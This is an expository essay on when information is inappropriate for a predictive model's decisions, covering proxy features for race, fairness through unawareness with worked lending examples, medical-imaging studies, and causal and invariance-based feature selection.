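# What makes information inappropriate for a model's decision: causal, legal and normative criteria

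## What does it mean for a model to use a piece of information?

A predictive model is a rule that takes information about a case and returns an estimate of something its user does not yet know. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals use them to find patients who need extra care, and judges in parts of the United States see model scores when deciding on bail. Developers fit the rule to past cases, and the fitted rule uses almost anything in the records that improves its estimates. That includes information that most people think should not count and information that the law forbids a decision-maker to act on.

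It is hard to specify which information a model should not use in a decision. One proposal allows only the causes of the outcome. Another requires that the decision about a person be the same as it would have been had that person been of a different race or sex. Discrimination law has its own tests, and particular professions have their own ideas of what is relevant. These standards often conflict over the same fact, and people who argue over them often mean different things by "use".

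Suppose a lender wants to predict whether applicants will default. Default is the target, the outcome the model learns to predict. A feature is any piece of information about a case that the model receives or can work out. The lender has five features for each applicant: group membership (such as race), zip code, income, repayment history and brand of phone. Group membership is a protected attribute, which means that law or morality restricts decisions based on it.

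### Training on a single number

The lender starts from past loans whose outcome it knows. The model produces a probability of default for each one, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between forecast and outcome into a penalty. The training program then adjusts the model's internal settings in whatever direction lowers the average penalty, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for the model $f$ that makes this average over the $n$ past loans as small as possible:

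$$L(f) = \frac{\ell(y_1, f(x_1)) + \ell(y_2, f(x_2)) + \dots + \ell(y_n, f(x_n))}{n}$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of loan $i$, $y_i$ records whether the borrower defaulted, and $\ell$ is the loss. Nothing in the expression refers to the reason a feature predicts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, describes the result: a model that minimises this average exploits every correlation in its training data, including those that will not hold elsewhere.

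Suppose a flexible model is trained on plentiful data with squared error as the loss. Without zip codes, the best forecast for an applicant is the default rate $p(x)$ among people who share her other features $x$. With zip codes, it is the rate $p(x,z)$ among people who also share her zip code $z$. Adding the zip code lowers the expected loss by $E[(p(x,z)-p(x))^2]$, the average squared gap between the two forecasts. This is positive whenever the zip code shifts the forecast for more than a negligible share of applicants. For a given set of shifts, the gain in accuracy is the same whether they occur because a local factory closed or because the zip code tracks race.

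A model can fail to learn the real explanation even when the data contain it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for a small neural network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The network's inputs are strings of plus and minus ones, and the correct label depends only on whether the first two entries differ. The third entry matches the label in most cases, but only by coincidence. The network learns to use the third entry first, and exponentially fast. Once it handles most cases with confidence, few errors remain to push it toward the true rule. It ends up wrong on nearly every case where the third entry doesn't match the label and right on nearly all the others, even with enough data to have learned the true rule if the coincidence were absent. The theorem covers an extreme setting, in which the exceptions become vanishingly rare as the inputs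 grow longer. For milder correlations, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

### Three meanings of "the model uses race"

Saying that a model uses race can mean that race is one of its inputs, which anyone can check by reading the list of input fields. It can also mean that someone could recover race from the other inputs or from the model's intermediate computations. Or it can mean that the output changes when race, or a feature tied to race, changes. People often switch between these claims, though each requires different evidence.

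Models can often recover race easily from data that doesn't state it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task that radiologists widely believed to be almost impossible. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The X-ray models scored 0.91 to 0.99. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave at most 0.65, so the obvious physical differences do not explain the result. In most cases, the models did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole.

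They also found that they could predict race from the internal state of models trained only to detect disease, and concluded that such models risk relying on it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) disputed that conclusion in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. In the usual test, researchers freeze the model, attach a new final layer to its internal numbers, and train that layer to predict race. Success shows that those numbers contain information about race, but not that the original final layer, which produces the diagnosis, gives that information any weight.

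Glocker and colleagues conclude that a model can use information only if it is recoverable from the model's internal state, but that being recoverable does not mean it is used. They illustrate this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model computes two numbers for each shape. The sum of the numbers determines the shape's colour, and the difference determines whether it is a cross or a circle. A model that reports colour needs both numbers, so anyone can perfectly recover from its internal state whether the shape is a cross or a circle, even though this has no bearing on the colour it reports.

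Unequal error rates don't establish whether a model uses race either. In one dataset, the disease model wrongly cleared 23 percent of Black patients' scans that showed a problem, against 20 percent for White patients. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set so that the racial groups matched in age and in how common disease was, this difference disappeared. But the model still detected fluid around the lungs in 72 percent of cases among Black patients and 78 percent among White patients. The makeup of the test set therefore explained some, but not all, of the apparent difference in how the model treated the groups.

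Testing whether information affects a model's output requires changing the information and measuring what happens. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this idea to "amnesic probing", a 2021 technique in which researchers delete a piece of information from a language model's internal state and measure the effect on its behaviour. How easily they could read the information beforehand was a poor guide to how much the model needed it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. Overwriting some late-stage internal values that accurately reveal the count doesn't change the answer, while overwriting some mid-stage values that reveal little about the count does. Failing to read race from one part of a model is therefore weak evidence that this part is harmless.

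### What "changing race" could mean

Changing only the race field on an applicant's form is different from supposing that she had lived as a member of another group, which could also have changed her income and address. A structural causal model distinguishes these two changes. It consists of a diagram of what causes what, an equation for each variable, and terms for unobserved factors.

The lender's diagram must include the applicant's savings, which the lender never sees. Arrows run from group membership to income, savings and zip code, because discrimination in jobs, inheritance and housing affects all three. Arrows also run from income and savings to zip code, repayment history, phone brand and default. No arrow runs from zip code, repayment history or phone brand to default. Those features predict default because they carry information about how much money the applicant has. One could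 dispute the absence of these arrows (a zip code might cause defaults if its residents all work for one failing employer), but the diagram makes the assumption explicit.

We can read four notions from it. The notation follows *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), where $A$ is group membership, $I$ is income, $S$ is savings, $Z$ is zip code and $Y$ is default.

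A variable's direct causes appear in its equation. Here $Y = f_Y(I, S, U_Y)$, where $U_Y$ stands for everything else that affects default, such as an illness next spring.

A variable's descendants are the variables it causes, directly or through intermediate steps, as in $A \to S \to Y$. Every other variable in this example, including default, is a descendant of group membership.

An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. $P(Y \mid do(Z=z))$ is the chance that an applicant would default if somebody assigned them to zip code $z$, while the conditional probability $P(Y \mid Z=z)$ is the default rate among people who live there. In the lender's diagram, the conditional rate varies between zip codes, but the rate under intervention is the same in all of them, because moving people at random would not change their income or savings.

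A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same individual if one fact had been different. For the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$, we write it as $\hat{Y}(a', u)$, where $a'$ is the other group and $u$ stands for this person's unobserved factors. Computing it takes three steps. First, we infer $u$ from what is known about the applicant, for instance that she earns more than expected given her circumstances. Then we set group membership to $a'$, keep $u$ fixed, and recompute income, savings, zip code and the rest in order. Finally, we run the model on the new values.

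Loftus and colleagues warn that no experiment can fully check such a claim. Two theories could both predict a default rate of one half whichever group applicants were assigned to, even if one held that group membership makes no difference to anyone and the other that changing it would reverse every person's outcome. Because the default rates would match under every intervention, an experiment couldn't show which theory is right about what would have happened to a particular applicant in the other group.

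A claim that the output "depends on race" has to specify what was changed and what was held fixed. If the lender leaves group membership off the form, there is no such field to edit, but changing group membership in the diagram may still move the prediction a long way, through income and zip code. We can use the same notation to distinguish information that can be recovered from a model from information the model uses. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), from research on recognising the intent of drones, proves that a trait $M$ can be readable from a model's internal state even when the distribution of outputs is identical under $do(M=m_1)$ and $do(M=m_2)$ for any two values $m_1$ and $m_2$.

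### Four complaints about a feature

Even when everyone agrees that a model uses a feature, they may object to it on quite different grounds.

The feature may be unreliable. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut as a feature that, during training, adds information about the target beyond what the other inputs provide, but adds none once the model is in use. Suppose one phone brand sold only cheap handsets in the years the lender's data cover, and then moved upmarket. The model would keep marking down people who own that brand, even though the brand no longer helped predict repayment.

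The other three complaints apply even to a feature that predicts well and keeps doing so. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of each from COMPAS, a commercial questionnaire that some American courts use to estimate the risk a defendant poses. One could object that a question about high-school grades has nothing to do with bail. Asking whether a defendant's parent was ever arrested seems unfair because nobody chooses their parents. And the court may have had no business knowing whether the defendant used heroin as a juvenile.

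One study surveyed 576 people in the United States and reports detailed results for 196 of them, all online workers. In this subsample, 71 percent thought it unfair to use education and school behaviour in bail decisions, and 67 percent thought it unfair to use the criminal history of family and friends, but only 24 percent objected to using substance abuse. None of the ten features in the survey was a protected attribute, yet most respondents rejected half of them. In a pilot survey, people most often gave relevance as their reason, in 74 percent of answers. The study covered one scenario in one country and measured what people think is fair, which is not the same as what is fair. Still, the results make it hard to treat discrimination as the only thing that can be wrong with a feature.

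The respondents agreed least about causal questions. On a scale where 1 is complete consensus, their agreement was below 0.2 both on whether membership of a protected group causes a given feature and on whether using the feature would harm such groups. This is a problem for any standard that starts from an agreed causal diagram.

The four complaints can overlap. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that models sometimes treat race or gender as a shortcut, which leads to systematic errors on minority groups, so a lender could object to using race just because it makes the model less accurate. But unreliability is the only complaint of the four that an accuracy test can detect, and only if the test data come from the conditions the model will face, so a model can pass every such test while relying on information about the defendant's parents.

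### When the target is wrong

All four complaints assume that the model is predicting the right target, but sometimes the target is the problem. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The developers had left race out of the inputs and trained the algorithm to predict what each patient would cost the following year, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

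Sicker patients cost more on average, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. The algorithm predicted cost with little racial bias, since patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same whatever their race, but it was a poor guide to illness. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected list by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

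Removing a feature would have been an odd remedy here, because a model that predicted cost perfectly would have had the same bias. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the target from cost to an index that combined cost and health, keeping the inputs and training process the same. With the original target, Black patients in the manufacturer's national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With the new target, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

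## Is it enough to withhold the forbidden attribute?

The lender's simplest option is to delete the group field before training, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. Applicants whose other features match then get the same forecast, whatever their group.

Withholding the attribute fits a common picture of impartiality, in which a fair judge doesn't look at who is standing in front of the bench. It is also easier for a computer than for a person, as Gillis concedes in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), a law review article on credit pricing, before attacking the approach. It is hard to show that a loan officer who has met an applicant ignored her race, but a company can guarantee that a field never entered its model, and a regulator can check this against a list of inputs. When Goldman Sachs faced a complaint that a man had received a credit line twenty times higher than his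 wife's, the bank replied that its algorithms were not given customers' gender.

The difficulty is that the rest of the application form may contain much of the same information.

### Eighteen percent and twelve percent

Strip the lender's data down to group membership and zip code. There are two groups of 1,000 applicants each. Members of the first group default at a rate of 10 percent, and members of the second at 20 percent. There are two zip codes, North and South. Of the second group 80 percent live in the South, and of the first group 20 percent do. Within each group, zip code makes no difference to default. (In the lender's full diagram, zip code also says something about an applicant's savings. Leaving that out makes zip code useful only as a sign of group membership.)

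| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 200 applicants, 20 defaults | 800 applicants, 80 defaults |
| Second group | 800 applicants, 160 defaults | 200 applicants, 40 defaults |
| Both groups | 1,000 applicants, 180 defaults | 1,000 applicants, 120 defaults |

A model that receives only the zip code can do no better than predict the overall default rate in each one. That is 180 out of 1,000, or 18 percent, for the South and 120 out of 1,000, or 12 percent, for the North. We can also write the forecast for zip code $z$ as a mixture of the two groups' rates:

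$$p(z) = 0.10 \times P(\text{first} \mid z) + 0.20 \times P(\text{second} \mid z) = 0.10 + 0.10 \times P(\text{second} \mid z)$$

A Southerner has a 0.8 chance of belonging to the second group, which gives a forecast of 0.18. A Northerner has a 0.2 chance, which gives 0.12. So the forecast is just a rescaled estimate of the chance that the applicant belongs to the second group.

Now suppose the model also has the group field. In the first group, 20 of 200 Southerners and 80 of 800 Northerners default, which is 10 percent in both places. In the second group, the rate is 20 percent in both places. Each group's default rate is therefore the best forecast for everyone in it, and the model puts no weight on zip code. If zip code is the model's only feature, it moves every forecast 3 percentage points from the overall average of 15 percent, which lowers the expected squared error by $0.03^2 = 0.0009$.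 Adding zip code to a model that already has the group field does not lower the error.

Deleting the group field makes the zip code matter, an effect statisticians call omitted-variable bias. The 6-point difference between South and North equals the 10-point difference in default rates between the groups multiplied by 0.6, the difference between the shares of each group that live in the South.

Withholding the group field narrows the gap between the two groups' average forecasts from 10 points to 3.6. With the field, the averages are 10 and 20 percent. Without it, the first group's average is $0.2 \times 18 + 0.8 \times 12 = 13.2$ percent and the second group's is 16.8 percent. Members of the first group who live in the South are worse off, because they get a forecast of 18 percent although only 10 percent of them default. If the lender refuses everyone with a forecast above 15 percent, it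 turns away 80 percent of the second group and 20 percent of the first.

If the lender deleted the zip code too, everyone would get 15 percent and the gap would vanish, but only because the lender could no longer tell applicants apart. (Training with the group field and then averaging over it also gives 15 percent here, but that isn't withholding.) On a real form, income and repayment history also differ between groups, and a lender that deleted every such field would have little left to predict with.

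### Removing inputs from mortgage data

Gillis tested withholding on mortgage applications from 1990, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had supplemented with details of applicants' finances, jobs and properties. The data show which applications lenders approved but not which borrowers later defaulted, so Gillis simulated the defaults. Gillis fitted a formula to the approval decisions, leaving out race, used it to give each applicant a probability of default, and scaled these probabilities to match a published default rate. Gillis then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict default using data on 2,000 applicants, with more than 40 variables each, and examined its predictions for another 2,000.

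Deleting a protected attribute did little to hide it. From the remaining variables, Gillis could predict whether an applicant was above the area's median age with an AUC of 0.84, and whether the applicant was married with an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing. Most of these variables were conventional ones, so a lender with shopping or phone data could probably do better. According to Gillis's text and graph, the mortgage variables also identified Black borrowers more accurately than zip codes did. (The printed AUCs are 0.86 for zip codes and 0.79 for the mortgage variables, which points the other way. The labels look swapped.)

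Gillis then removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race, along with race itself. The gap between the median forecasts for white and minority applicants was narrower than when the model lacked only race, but it did not close. Some of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer variables gives everyone more similar forecasts.

The simulation shows that a disparity can remain after the most obviously suspect variables are removed, but not how much of that disparity comes from inferred race. Race played no part in the formula that generated the defaults, so a model could find differences in simulated risk without reconstructing race. But the formula came from the decisions of actual lenders. If those lenders discriminated, leaving race out of the formula would have shifted some of the discrimination onto whatever correlated with race, just as the zip code picked up weight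 in the two-group example.

### When blindness widens the gap

Withholding the attribute narrowed the gap between the two groups of loan applicants, but it can also widen a gap. Gillis illustrates this with a separate simulation about college attendance. In it, ability is equally common among white and minority applicants, and able people default less. The lender can't observe ability but can see who went to college. Colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so many able ones never attended. Not having attended is therefore weaker evidence of low ability for a minority applicant than for a white one.

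A model without race has to treat the missing degree the same way for everyone. If most of the training data comes from white applicants, that treatment will be roughly right for them. White applicants usually do make up most of the data. In 2000, for example, Black applicants accounted for less than a tenth of the mortgage applications that American lenders reported. In Gillis's simulation, the model without race predicted higher risk for minority applicants, and adding race narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

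Gillis doesn't claim that including race generally helps, and in the two-group example it nearly triples the gap. The effect depends on why group membership predicts default, which is hard to know in advance, so somebody has to measure it. (Whether the law would let a lender include race for this purpose is a separate question.)

Why an attribute predicts default also determines what happens as lenders collect more data. In the lender's diagram, group membership predicts default only through income and savings. If the lender could see both, neither the group field nor the zip code would improve the forecast, and a model trained for accuracy would gain nothing by reconstructing race. Age may be different because, as Gillis points out, an older borrower is less likely to live long enough to repay, which connects age to default directly. A model trained on purchase histories will tend to infer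 age from what people buy, and more detailed histories will bring its forecasts closer to those of a model with the age field.

### Scans without a race field

Medical images are a harder case because there is no field to delete. Gichoya and colleagues, whose models recognised patients' self-reported race from X-rays, also tried to remove that information from the images. Models still performed well when trained on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays, and did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. The team did not identify which image features revealed race, and concluded that making imaging models "colorblind" could be impossible.

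Later studies suggest that race may be easier to hide from a model than the X-ray results implied. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) used echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). Its models predicted age and sex accurately but race less well, and their race predictions did not carry over well to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the models inferred race from confounders, meaning other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that image augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

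Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that diagnostic models use race and other demographic traits as shortcuts. They trained thousands of models, measured how easily they could read demographic traits from each model's internal state, and compared this with the gap in error rates between groups. Models that encoded more about a trait tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and as high as 0.82 for age on another task.

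A correlation across models could have other causes, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that encoding a trait does not imply using it. Their attempts to correct the models provide more persuasive evidence. Ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Training methods designed to correct demographic shortcuts, including one that removes group information from the model's internal state, could close this gap while keeping overall accuracy similar. But the improvements in fairness did not reliably carry over to data from elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, the models that were fairer on the original hospital's data tended to be less fair on the outside data.

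Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied six existing image models, four trained on everyday photographs and two on medical images. For each of 24 patient traits, they subtracted the part of the model's internal numbers that a linear formula could predict from the trait, then refitted the final layer that makes the diagnosis. They could read race from the models with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, with an average AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018, twelve times as much. Removing race also barely changed the average gap in diagnostic AUC between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUC, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

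CheXzero, a leading chest X-ray model, appears in the evidence on both sides of this dispute. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that the model encoded race to a greater degree than radiologists did and underdiagnosed Black, female and younger patients, with larger disparities than the radiologists showed. When Kim and colleagues deleted race from the model, its diagnostic AUC fell by 0.0013.

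The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues removed only the information about race that a linear formula could find, and a more flexible model could still recover race from the remainder with an AUC of 0.91. They also left the image models unchanged, while Yang and colleagues trained theirs for diagnosis, which is closer to what hospitals commonly deploy. Finally, Kim and colleagues compared overall accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual patients' scores change. Hiding race from an imaging model seems to be hard. How much diagnoses depend on race probably varies with the model and the disease.

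### The defenders' reply

A defender of withholding can accept all of this. Without the group field, the lender's model cannot give different forecasts to two applicants whose forms are otherwise identical. This rules out explicit differential treatment, which is clearly valuable where the law requires it, and anyone with the list of inputs can verify that the field is absent. Some people would call this procedure fair whatever its effect on the gap between groups.

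Gillis answers that, with enough data, the procedure no longer does what it is meant to do. A lender whose model has picked up age from shopping records is taking age into account, even if age is not among the model's inputs. This seems right about age, but the two-group example is less clear. Everyone in the South gets 18 percent, including members of the first group, so a defender can call this treatment by address. A critic will reply that address matters only because it correlates with group membership. Although both accept the numbers in the table, they disagree about what counts as treating someone by group.

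Withholding the attribute guarantees even less when a lender acts in bad faith. The lender could delete the group field, add zip codes because they track the group, and still show the regulator a list of inputs that doesn't include the group.

Checking the list is also the only check that doesn't require the withheld attribute. Nobody could calculate the averages of 13.2 and 16.8 percent from a file that doesn't record group membership. Gillis wants regulators to run a lender's pricing rule on hypothetical borrowers before the lender uses it, to see whether similar borrowers get similar prices and whether disparities grow compared with the lender's old method. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that imaging datasets include self-reported race where possible. None of this requires giving the attribute to the model, because the lender can keep the group field out of the inputs and still store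 it for testing.

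## Should a model use only the causes of what it predicts?

Withholding rules features out by name and lets in everything else. A stricter rule keeps every feature out unless it helps to cause the outcome. Of the direct causes of default in its full diagram, the lender can see only income, so its model would have to run on income alone. It would lose zip code, phone brand and repayment history, which are only signs of how much money an applicant has. (Group membership causes default indirectly, so its status depends on whether indirect causes count.)

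Few lenders would willingly give up repayment history. People defend the causes-only rule for three different reasons, which support using different features.

### Why insist on causes?

The most common reason for using only causes is stability. Losing an income makes a loan harder to repay in any city, but a brand of phone predicts default only while the same sort of people keep buying it. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, restate the theorem behind this intuition. If the features include every direct cause of the outcome, and a new setting differs from the old one only because something has shifted the features, by any amount, then a predictor built on the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error. But when the shifts are mild, other predictors can do much better.

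Another reason to use only causes is that applicants adapt. If word got out that the lender favoured an expensive brand of phone, people would borrow one for the application. This wouldn't make them likelier to repay, so the brand would soon stop predicting repayment. An applicant who raises her income to qualify, by contrast, does become a safer borrower. But features protect a lender only if they are hard to fake, and causes aren't always the hardest. An applicant can overstate her income without earning more, whereas she can't easily fake five years of repayments, even though these cause nothing in the diagram.

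The remaining reason is that a lender owes an explanation to the people it turns down. Suppose people with long hair repaid less often. An applicant rejected for her long hair would want to know what it had to do with repayment, and the lender would have no answer. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) has a similar example, in which race affects both hair colour and repayment, but hair colour does not affect repayment. The paper suggests that this may be why basing a loan's price on hair colour seems unfair. Credit rating also depends on race, but it lies on the path from race to repayment and still predicts repayment once race is known.

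*An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Solutions to the Problems* (2019) considers a credit model that checks whether an applicant's name appears in her email address, which might indicate whether she has a job. An applicant who learned that the lender had rejected her over her email address would be unlikely to guess that employment was the real issue. But the same work concedes that many traditional credit variables aren't direct causes either. For example, overdrawing a current account is a sign of the financial instability that leads to default, rather than a cause of default itself, but a customer can see the connection and act on it. This argument therefore supports using features that have an intelligible link to a cause, even if they aren't causes themselves. Under that looser standard, the lender could use repayment history again.

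People who disagree about such features often disagree about what causes what. Boyarskaya argues in *What Is a Proxy and Why Is It a Problem?* that any rigorous discussion of proxies has to identify the causal relationships that each commentator assumes. For instance, someone who thought that long hair made people less likely to get job offers might find it less absurd for a lender to consider hair length, though not much fairer.

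### Testing for invariance

Researchers have turned the stability argument into a test that doesn't require a causal diagram. It does require data from several environments, such as different cities, hospitals or years. Let $S$ be a set of features and $X_S$ their values. The set is acceptable if the outcome depends on it in the same way everywhere:

$$P^{e}(Y \mid X_S) = P^{e'}(Y \mid X_S) \quad \text{for all environments } e \text{ and } e'$$

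Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the complete set of direct causes passes this test if the differences between environments do not act directly on the outcome and there is no hidden confounder, meaning an unobserved variable that affects both a feature and the outcome. A set that leaves out some direct causes can fail.

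The method, invariant causal prediction, tries every subset of the features. In its simplest form, it fits one formula to the pooled data for each subset and discards the subset if the leftover errors follow different distributions in different environments. It returns only the features that all the remaining subsets share. If the test wrongly discards the true set of causes at most 5 percent of the time, the method returns only true causes at least 95 percent of the time. This is because whenever the true set remains, any feature shared by all the remaining subsets must belong to it.

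We can add a second city to the simplified lending example, with the same two groups and two zip codes. The new city has 1,500 applicants from the first group and 500 from the second. Half of each group lives in the South, and each group defaults at the same rate as in the first city.

| Features in the set | Default rate, first city | Default rate, second city | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
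| None | 15% | 12.5% | No |
| Zip code | South 18%, North 12% | 12.5% in both | No |
| Group | 10% and 20% | 10% and 20% | Yes |
| Group and zip code | 10% and 20%, in either zip code | 10% and 20%, in either zip code | Yes |

The last two sets remain, and the only feature they share is group membership. The method, working as designed, has therefore selected the one feature that the lender may not use. With data on income and savings, from cities where the groups' finances differed, it could select those features instead. If the two cities had been identical, every set would have remained, including the empty one, so the method would have selected nothing.

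Trying every subset of features soon becomes impractical, since 25 features have more than 33 million subsets. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed learning what information to keep from the features instead. One part of the model, $\phi$, turns the features into new numbers, and another part, $f$, turns those numbers into a prediction. Training minimises the total loss over all environments, but the same $f$ must be the best choice in each environment.

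That constraint is hard to enforce directly. In the practical version, $f$ just multiplies the output of $\phi$ by a number $w$, which stays fixed at 1, and training minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term is large when rescaling the model's output would reduce the loss in that environment. Suppose $\phi$ relies on zip code. An output that separates South from North suits the first city, but in the second city the zip codes don't differ, so shrinking the output would reduce the loss there. The penalty therefore favours a $\phi$ that ignores zip code.

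### The hospital and the asthma patients

In a well-known case of a model learning the wrong thing, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of scans from one system and about 1 percent from the other. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from these systems, but 0.815 on scans from a third. A network could identify which of the two systems a scan came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, and ranking scans by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia network could therefore have achieved much of its score by recognising the hospital system, which does not cause pneumonia.

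*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the other case, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a simple statistical formula, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients. A separate system that learned readable rules from the same data had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and they feared that the network had learned the same thing. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients with asthma, who were among those who most needed care.

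The asthma case is a poor argument for using only causes, though people often cite it as one. Asthma did help to cause survival in those hospitals, by getting patients into intensive care, so a causes-only rule would have kept it as a feature. The problem looks more like the wrong target than the wrong feature, because the developers needed to know who would die without intensive care, but their data recorded who died with the care each patient received.

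Newer studies include clearer cases. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) uses a lung-cancer example with three features: smoking, diet and lung volume. Models that used all three predicted slightly better on a second observational study. Models limited to smoking and diet did better on a randomised trial, because including lung volume had distorted the other models' estimate of smoking's effect. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses causal information to build features automatically. The system kept its advantage when its developers made slight or moderate changes to how the outcome depends on its causes, but lost it when they made larger changes.

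### Sixteen tasks

These examples show that non-causal features can fail, but not how often they do. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They divided each dataset into domains, trained models in some and tested them in another. In the diabetes task, for instance, the domains were racial groups.

The features were sorted using published research and expert advice. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A wider "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity, which raises the risk of diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment. High blood pressure was in neither set because diabetes contributes to it.

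Among about 42,000 trained models, those using all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both familiar and new domains, up to the margin of error. They also tended to lose less accuracy in new domains, and in 7 tasks the drop was significantly smaller than for models limited to causal features. In the eight tasks with enough domains to test them, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks where it was tried.

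The comparison with the strict causal set is a little unfair because the models trained on it had so little information. Several tasks had only four or five features that counted as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks these models did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. The arguably causal set is a fairer comparison. It came much closer to the full set, and its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from the full set's in 15 tasks. But it didn't outperform the full set either, which is some evidence against the view that causal features generalize better to new settings.

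Nastl and Hardt add that social scientists never had much reason to expect this. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but improved them much less in California. Class size was presumably a cause in both states, yet its effect differed.

### Two replies

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examines the three datasets in which causal features underperformed by the widest margins. It measures how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains (concept shift). Many of the largest changes were in features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income data, while the relation barely changed for many non-causal features. Because causal mechanisms should stay the same across domains, Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the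 classification was wrong or that hidden confounders affected the data.

They also built an artificial example in which the causal model can perform better. The outcome is $y = ax + s\,b^{\top}r + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is the causal feature and $r$ holds the features labeled non-causal. (The equation doesn't justify that label, since $r$ helps to generate $y$.) In training, $s = 1$. The model with all the features performs better if $s$ is still 1 in testing, but the model with only $x$ performs better if $s$ flips to $-1$.

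Let $V$ be the variance of $b^{\top}r$, and suppose that $x$ and $r$ are unrelated. Beyond the unavoidable noise, the full model's expected squared error is $(1-s)^2V$ and the causal model's is $s^2V$. These are equal at $s = 1/2$, so dropping the non-causal features reduces the error only if they lose more than half their predictive strength. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in their own simulations that using only causal features gave better predictions only when the shift was strong.

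This reply saves the theory but gives less support to the rule. If we must check each supposed cause for stability before letting the model use it, then stability is the criterion for selection, and a stable non-cause would also meet it. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a correlation produced by a common cause can be highly stable when both causal links are natural phenomena that don't vary between settings.

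Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the problem to hidden confounders, and the lender's diagram shows why. Suppose that, among applicants with the same income, 5 percent of those with savings default and 25 percent of those without. The default rate at that income is then 15 percent in a city where half of them have savings, and 21 percent in a city where a fifth do. Income is a true cause, but its relation to default differs between the cities because savings are missing from the data. Zip code and repayment history carry information about savings, so adding them can make the forecast more stable. Reddy and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They also give an example in which the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls, and so does a model trained with invariant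 risk minimisation.

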